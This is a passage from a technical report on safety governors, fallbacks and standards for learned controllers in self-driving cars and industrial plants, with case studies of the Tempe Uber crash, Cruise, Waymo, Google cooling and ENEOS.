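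They tested the algorithm on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company, using 16 clear-weather scenes in which 7,565 labelled objects posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 of these and left 163 possible misses, which the researchers inspected by hand. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other ten, the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. They found no real misses. This is encouraging, but many of the 7,565 labels mark the same vehicles in successive frames, so they are far from independent tests.

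In simulation, Bansal and colleagues removed a vehicle in the car's path from the governor's copy of Apollo's object list. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately, but at higher speeds there were more collisions.

The proof covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, but not, for example, a child running into the road. The governor corrects missed detections and leaves every other decision to the planner. It can only brake, and it stops braking once Apollo also detects the obstacle. If a deer jumps out and Apollo then recognises it, the governor hands back control even if the car goes on to hit the deer, because swerving might cause a worse collision.

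### When the checker listens to the planner

A checker without lane information can stop the vehicle unnecessarily for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce such stops by letting the two channels exchange information.

In one line of research, the governor identifies the missed obstacle to the planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the governor's check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the governor brakes. The usual safety argument still holds because the governor checks every plan.

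In the other direction, the governor uses the neural network's estimate of the lane markings to decide how to respond to obstacles. It brakes for those in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. This is more controversial because, as the researchers note, safety standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverified output from machine learning.

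They tested the second link in a simulator by making the driving network ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each design and position.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
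| Governor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle near the lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both governors stopped the car, which ended the run. The researchers tested the first link in a different simulator, with a planner that could accept new constraints, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

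The extra progress has a cost if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone makes the car behave dangerously, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the governor. The probability of danger is then f₁ with Perception Simplex, but

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

when the governor uses lane information. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal. It need not be. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 10 to about 50 percent, compared with 91 percent for the network alone. In practice, this might be a stopped lorry that the network misses as an obstacle and whose position the governor, relying on misplaced lane markings, assigns to the next lane.

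How much this matters depends on how often the two failures coincide. The paper treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in the test system, one network produces both from the same cameras and lidar, so low sun or heavy rain could make both fail at once. The lane link seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding needless stops, provided someone first measures how often both fail together.

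### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Object according to the software | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
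| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changes between a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first assumed to be standing still | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The car hit her at about 39 mph (17 m/s). Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking across the road.

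Uber had defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. If the collision was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to its limits. If not, it slowed gently and alerted the human operator. The operator was supposed to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

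Removing the one-second wait alone would have made little difference. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, ignoring any brake delay. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

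At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of 2.7 m/s². Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The revised software keeps an object's history when its classification changes. It also brakes as hard as its limits allow when it can no longer avoid a crash but can make it less severe.

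Bansal and colleagues list this death among crashes in which the software failed to detect an obstacle. In the NTSB's timeline, the software tracked an object until the impact but got its path wrong, which suggests a different problem. A checker that tests only whether the planner has registered an obstacle might have stayed inactive. One that compared the distance to any object near the lane with the stopping distance would have been more likely to activate, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

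Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision-avoidance functions for pedestrians and cyclists, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that made things worse

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

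Cruise later told the US road safety regulator that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. In this case, the choice of fallback relied on incorrect perception. A governor that checks whether the road ahead is clear before a recovery manoeuvre can still miss a person under the car, where ordinary driving sensors have a poor view. After any contact that might involve a person, the safer default is to remain stationary until someone confirms that the car can move.

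### San Francisco, 2025: many fallbacks at once

Stopping can cause problems too. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection, where other cars had to swerve around them. Waymo operates hundreds of robotaxis in the city, but it was unclear how many were on the road at the time.

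Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. On the day of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a sudden backlog of requests, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

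A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive six. If an outage raises requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars that each followed a cautious rule are waiting and blocking the streets, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

The fallback had a common cause of failure because every car needed the same group of people at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars getting in the way after an earthquake or during a fire. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system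 treats each car as independent.

Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This changed the threshold for asking a person when an outage explains why a signal is dark. The change should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually chaotic. Tests of a single car would not reveal the original problem or show whether the new threshold solves it. Engineers need to simulate the whole fleet, including the people who answer the requests and the network that connects them to the cars.

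### Standards and rules

The main documents divide the subject between them.

| Document | Monitoring | Fallback | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (functional safety) | Detect hardware and software faults that could cause harm | Reach a safe state in time | Analyse the impact of each change |
| ISO 21448 (safety of the intended function) | Look for situations in which a fault-free system is unsafe, including after release | Reduce the risk, for example by restricting use | Reassess when new hazards emerge |
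| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Watch how AI components perform in service | Use measures such as redundancy or supervision where a model falls short | Renew the safety argument after retraining |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Detect failures, the limits of permitted use and whether the driver is available | Ask the driver to take over, then stop the car if nobody responds | Follows Regulation 156 |
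| UN Regulation 156 (software updates) | Keep track of the software version in each type of vehicle | Restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an update fails | Check whether the update affects the vehicle's approval |

ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, sets targets for hardware failures and a disciplined process for writing software. But as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, a car with no faults can still make a bad driving decision. ISO 21448 partly covers that gap. It would apply to Uber's decision to discard an object's history, which was a design choice, not a malfunction. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to components that engineers train instead of program. None of the three prescribes a particular governor or following distance.

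UN Regulation 157 is more specific. A car that reaches the limits of its system generally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which it normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 metres in those ten seconds and needs another 50 to stop at that braking rate. Throughout, the system must still handle any sudden danger by itself. The regulation is written for cars with someone in the driver's seat, so it doesn't fit a robotaxi. UN negotiators aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The draft relied on a documented safety case, audits of the manufacturer and reports from cars in service.

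The United States does not apply these UN regulations, so they did not govern any of the three American cases. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving systems and recommended requiring companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary.

Regulation 156 comes closest to the parameter rollback described earlier, because it requires a car to recover from a failed update. But this requirement concerns updates that fail to install properly. A retrained network can install correctly and still make the car brake too late, and only a promotion gate or a governor would catch that. The regulation also assumes that software versions can be identified. A manufacturer can number and assess the network it releases each month, but a car that adjusted its own parameters on every journey would soon be running software that no approval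 authority had on record.

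## How are these monitors used in industrial control?

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations separated control from protection long before anyone used neural networks to run them. A typical process plant has four layers. The *basic control system* keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. *Alarms* alert operators to deviations so they can correct them. A *safety instrumented system*, or trip system, uses its own sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state. If the pressure still rises, *mechanical relief*, such as a spring-loaded valve or a bursting disc, releases material without electronics.

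### A reactor that loses its cooling

Suppose a neural network controls the feed and coolant of the reactor described earlier. The reactor runs at 350 kelvin, which is 8 kelvin above its coolant and within the stability limit of 12.7 kelvin for that difference. If the cooling jacket did not remove heat, the reaction would warm the reactor by 0.8 kelvin a minute.

Now the network wrongly closes the coolant valve. Heat production grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 12.7 kelvin, so the time until the temperature has risen by ΔT is

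t = 15.9 × (1 − e^(−ΔT/12.7)) minutes.

This leaves out the using up of the reactants, as before, and the temperature runs away completely after 15.9 minutes.

| Layer | Action | Time after the valve closes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | The network should reopen the valve but doesn't | – |
| Alarm | Alerts an operator at 355 kelvin | 5.2 minutes |
| Trip system | Stops the feed and starts emergency cooling at 360 kelvin | 8.7 minutes |
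| Mechanical relief | A disc bursts if the pressure reaches its limit | Only if the trip fails |

The operator has three and a half minutes between the alarm and the trip to find out what is wrong. If the emergency cooling can remove 3 kelvin a minute, it has to start before the reactor reaches 367 kelvin, 11.7 minutes after the valve closes. The trip system therefore has three minutes to work.

None of these numbers depends on the network. The trip system compares the reading from its own thermometer with 360, and would do the same if a person or a conventional program had closed the valve. This makes it an algorithm-agnostic governor, although plants had such systems well before the term existed.

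It is also simpler than the governors for cars and aircraft because it doesn't examine proposed commands. It can wait for the measured temperature to cross the limit because the process is slow. At 360 kelvin the reactor warms by about 1.8 kelvin a minute, so if the system checks every second, the temperature passes the limit by at most 0.03 kelvin before a check detects it. Once tripped, the system stays tripped until an operator resets it.

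The separation also has to keep out attackers. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's computer network and tried to reprogram them.

### What a trip setting can still assume

The trip's logic contains nothing about the controller, but the engineers who chose 360 kelvin may have had the old controller's habits in mind.

Suppose the network learns that running at 340 kelvin improves the product. The reaction is then less than half as fast, so with the same feed, more than twice as much unreacted material builds up in the vessel. If the cooling fails and the reactor warms to 360 kelvin, the trip acts as designed. But the extra material produces heat at up to 3.9 kelvin a minute and the emergency cooling can remove only 3, so the temperature keeps rising.

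The conventional controller never ran the reactor that cold, so nobody had to consider this case. The remedy is to add another limit based on the chemistry, such as stopping the feed below 345 kelvin. A team that installs a learned controller should therefore check the trip settings against every state the controller could reach, including those no earlier controller reached.

### Why a shutdown can be dangerous

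Tripping a reactor can create new hazards and disrupt the units around it. Cold water in the jacket can thicken the contents until the stirrer stalls. The reactants may then settle into layers and react all at once when someone restarts the stirrer. Upstream units keep producing feed that must be stored or flared, and downstream units lose their supply. Restarting the reactor takes it back through the cool range in which unreacted material builds up, often with operators doing the controller's work by hand.

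An emergency shutdown is expensive even when it causes no harm. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes the emergency shutdown of a hydrogen fuelling station for ships as costly and disruptive, and proposes software to help operators avoid it. Plants therefore need both an emergency shutdown system that rarely fails and a controller that seldom makes a shutdown necessary.

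### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels*, which specify how reliably a safety function must work. A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies them to process plants.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent demands |
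|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

A level applies to the whole function, from the thermometer to the valve. Suppose the reactor's trip develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and engineers test it every year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the trip fails when needed is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200, which is level 2. Testing twice a year would halve that chance.

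A controller that triggers the trip more often leads to more accidents, even though the trip's probability of failing on each demand stays the same. If a conventional controller lets the reactor reach 360 kelvin once in ten years, the trip fails on 1 demand in 200, and the relief disc fails on 1 in 100, then the vessel ruptures about once in 200,000 years. With a learned controller that lets the reactor reach that temperature once a year, the vessel ruptures about once in 20,000 years. If the reactor reaches it more than once a year, the engineers have to use the last column of the table. These figures also assume that the layers fail independently, which can be badly wrong, as explained in the two-channel argument.

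Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that a basic control system, whatever kind of controller it uses, fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build it to the standard for safety systems. Showing by testing alone that a learned controller achieves even this rate would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

### Google's data centres

The best-known learned controller in industry runs cooling equipment in Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the fans, pumps and chillers, and staff decided whether to apply them. This saved around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

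The staff found the recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out, so Google let the software control the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The software, which runs in the cloud, collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use.
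3. The software discards actions if its confidence in them is low or if they break limits set by the data centre's operators, and chooses the most efficient of the rest.
4. The local control system checks the chosen action against limits of its own before carrying it out.

If the learned controller breaks a safety constraint, or an operator leaves AI mode, the local system gradually switches to conventional rules so that the equipment doesn't jump from one setting to another. These rules are the backup controller. They keep the cooling running, because shutting everything off, as the reactor's trip shuts off its feed, would overheat the servers.

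Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months. This figure comes only from the company. They also state that they gave up some savings to keep the software within a narrow operating range for safety. The 40 percent reported for the earlier system may not be comparable, since neither account explains how the two figures relate.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not classify Google's controller as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms that it is, because the controller may be a form of predictive control. The local control system checks the same limits whichever method the controller uses.

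### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial in much more detail. The researchers worked with Trane, which makes building control systems, and adapted the data-centre algorithm to a university campus and to a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

The learning controller retrained every day on all data collected so far. Every five minutes, it considered 100,000 possible actions and dropped those predicted to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally tried another to gather information.

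The building's limits were of two types. The 59 limits on actions, such as the permitted range of a temperature setting, were easy to enforce because the software could check each action before sending it. The 24 limits on measurements, such as water temperatures, depended on what happened next. For these, the software required

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ is the spread of their predictions, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. If the networks predict a peak of 7.0 °C on average with a spread of 0.3, and α is 2, the software allows the action only if the limit is at least 7.6 °C. Luo and colleagues say plainly that this works only if the predictions are right. Small violations were acceptable in these buildings. They would not be in the reactor.

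The conventional controller had used nearly the same settings every day, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the settings. They still predicted the next measurements well, but their predictions could not be used to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The networks would probably share this mistake, as in the robot arm's ensemble, so σ would stay small. Luo and colleagues caught the problem with a test much like a promotion gate. They changed one setting slightly, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compared the predicted change in energy use with what experts expected.

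The building's own management system also checked each action and could alter it. If no action looked safe, control returned to the conventional rules, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. This could happen because facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and the limits sometimes contradicted each other, leaving no permitted action.

To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the two controllers for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. Both controllers sometimes broke the measurement limits, at about the same rate.

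The comparison is careful, but the figures come from the companies that built the system, and the survey classes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The trials also show why novelty alarms would be a nuisance in a plant, since cleaning a heat exchanger or recalibrating a sensor shifts the data abruptly even though the change is an improvement.

### A chemical plant in Japan

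The chemical company ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller in production for longer. At its plant in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not solved the problem.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how ENEOS introduced a reinforcement-learning algorithm from Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems. Engineers trained the algorithm on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, it only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. Then it took direct control, within limits set by fixed rules. The plant's alarms and *interlocks* (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could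 switch back to conventional operation at any time.

It ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. The companies agreed on permanent use in March 2023, after a field test of nearly a year, according to Yokogawa (2023). In 2026, an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model and had cut steam use by about 40 percent.

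All of this comes from the vendor and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. The 40 percent is relative to manual control, not to another automatic controller. Four years is an impressive run, but it amounts to 35,000 hours. With 95 percent confidence, that supports a claim of at most one problem in about 12,000 hours, well short of the 100,000 hours in IEC 61511. The article also doesn't say how often the fixed limits or the interlocks intervened, which would help show whether the controller works well on its own or relies on them.

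Operators are still the backup controller for the valves, but they now get far less practice at adjusting them. Before 2022, they made about 35,000 adjustments a year.

ENEOS chose a column where errors would mostly waste steam and reduce product quality, and it kept existing controllers where they worked well. The manager said that the AI must never be the only safety barrier.

### AI inside or beside the safety function

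In all three deployments, the learned controller works beside conventional protection. Standards bodies are more wary of putting AI inside the safety function, for example by letting a neural network decide when to trip a reactor. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already advised against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

The main document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers advice and sets no requirements.

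TR 5469 sorts applications by *usage level*. At level A1, AI makes automatic decisions within a safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour keep it from affecting the safety function. The report also sorts AI by technology class. Existing safety standards fully cover class I, partly cover class II and do not cover class III.

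Flehmig and colleagues designed their hydrogen software for level D. It estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the flammable range. If the concentration does reach that range, a separate shutdown system closes the valves regardless of the forecast. The team tested the software on data recorded during experiments in an open-ended channel, not at a working station.

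Two things weaken the claim that such software can't affect safety. The forecast and the shutdown system may use the same sensors, so one faulty reading can cause errors in both. An operator who sees a reassuring forecast may also wait longer before shutting the station down by hand. The average forecasting error was about 0.018. This appears to be a fraction by volume, which would make it nearly half of the 4 percent at which hydrogen becomes flammable.

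A learned controller that moves valves is even harder to place at level D. It can't disable the reactor's trip, but it can create situations where the trip is needed more often, which looks more like the indirect effect of level C.

For systems that contain AI, TR 5469 suggests three arrangements: a switch to a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps actions within safe limits, and several AI components whose outputs are combined by voting. Its introduction, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), also addresses systems that keep learning. Continued learning undermines verification because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Flehmig and colleagues read level D as permitting models that update in service, because the safety function doesn't rely on them.

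A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Its first part will contain the requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. According to the scope published in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the document again covers conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and is to be applied together with existing safety standards. Voting on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

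### What governments ask for

In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries published joint advice for operators of power grids, waterworks and other essential plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led the work with its Australian counterpart, is voluntary. Several of its recommendations describe a governor:

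- Define thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.
- Record a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup.
- Make sure that the AI can fail, or that staff can bypass it, without disrupting critical operations.
- Find out how many false alarms to expect for each real one.

The second item covers rollback but not physical recovery.

CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before anyone notices. This advice is hard to reconcile with the deployments above, since Google removed the human step because it took too much effort, and ENEOS installed its controller to relieve people of constant adjustments. Having operators approve every action would bring back the old workload, but an operator who only watches may have three and a half minutes to diagnose a failing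 reactor. More practically, CISA suggests adding human decisions at particular points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or the AI changes the control logic.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also expects AI to erode manual skills, and recommends that staff learn to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own observations.

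Nuclear regulators are moving towards allowing autonomous operation, with similar reservations. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule in 2026 that anticipates autonomous operation of very small reactors. In a 2024 review of its rules, the commission expected roles that matter for safety to use models based on physics rather than learned ones. Grosvenor and colleagues follow this division in their design for such a reactor, but the design is a proposal and has not been deployed.

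### Self-evolving safety components in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027, sets binding rules for machines such as industrial robots. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and learned safety systems built into a machine.

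A camera system that detects people nearby and stops a robot needs the independent assessment if it is a neural network that keeps learning. This rule doesn't apply if a conventional light curtain stops the robot and the network only plans efficient movements. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning components out of the safety function and guard them with a separate system.

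The planning network still has to meet other conditions if its behaviour evolves. It must not make the robot act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable changes in behaviour after the sale. A conventional governor that enforces the movement space could provide much of the evidence that the robot will stay within its task and movement limits, whatever the network learns.

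The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is less clear how the regulation applies to a network that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. If a customer retrains the network and creates a new hazard that the manufacturer did not plan for and that calls for new protective measures, the retraining can count as a substantial modification. In that case, the customer takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.
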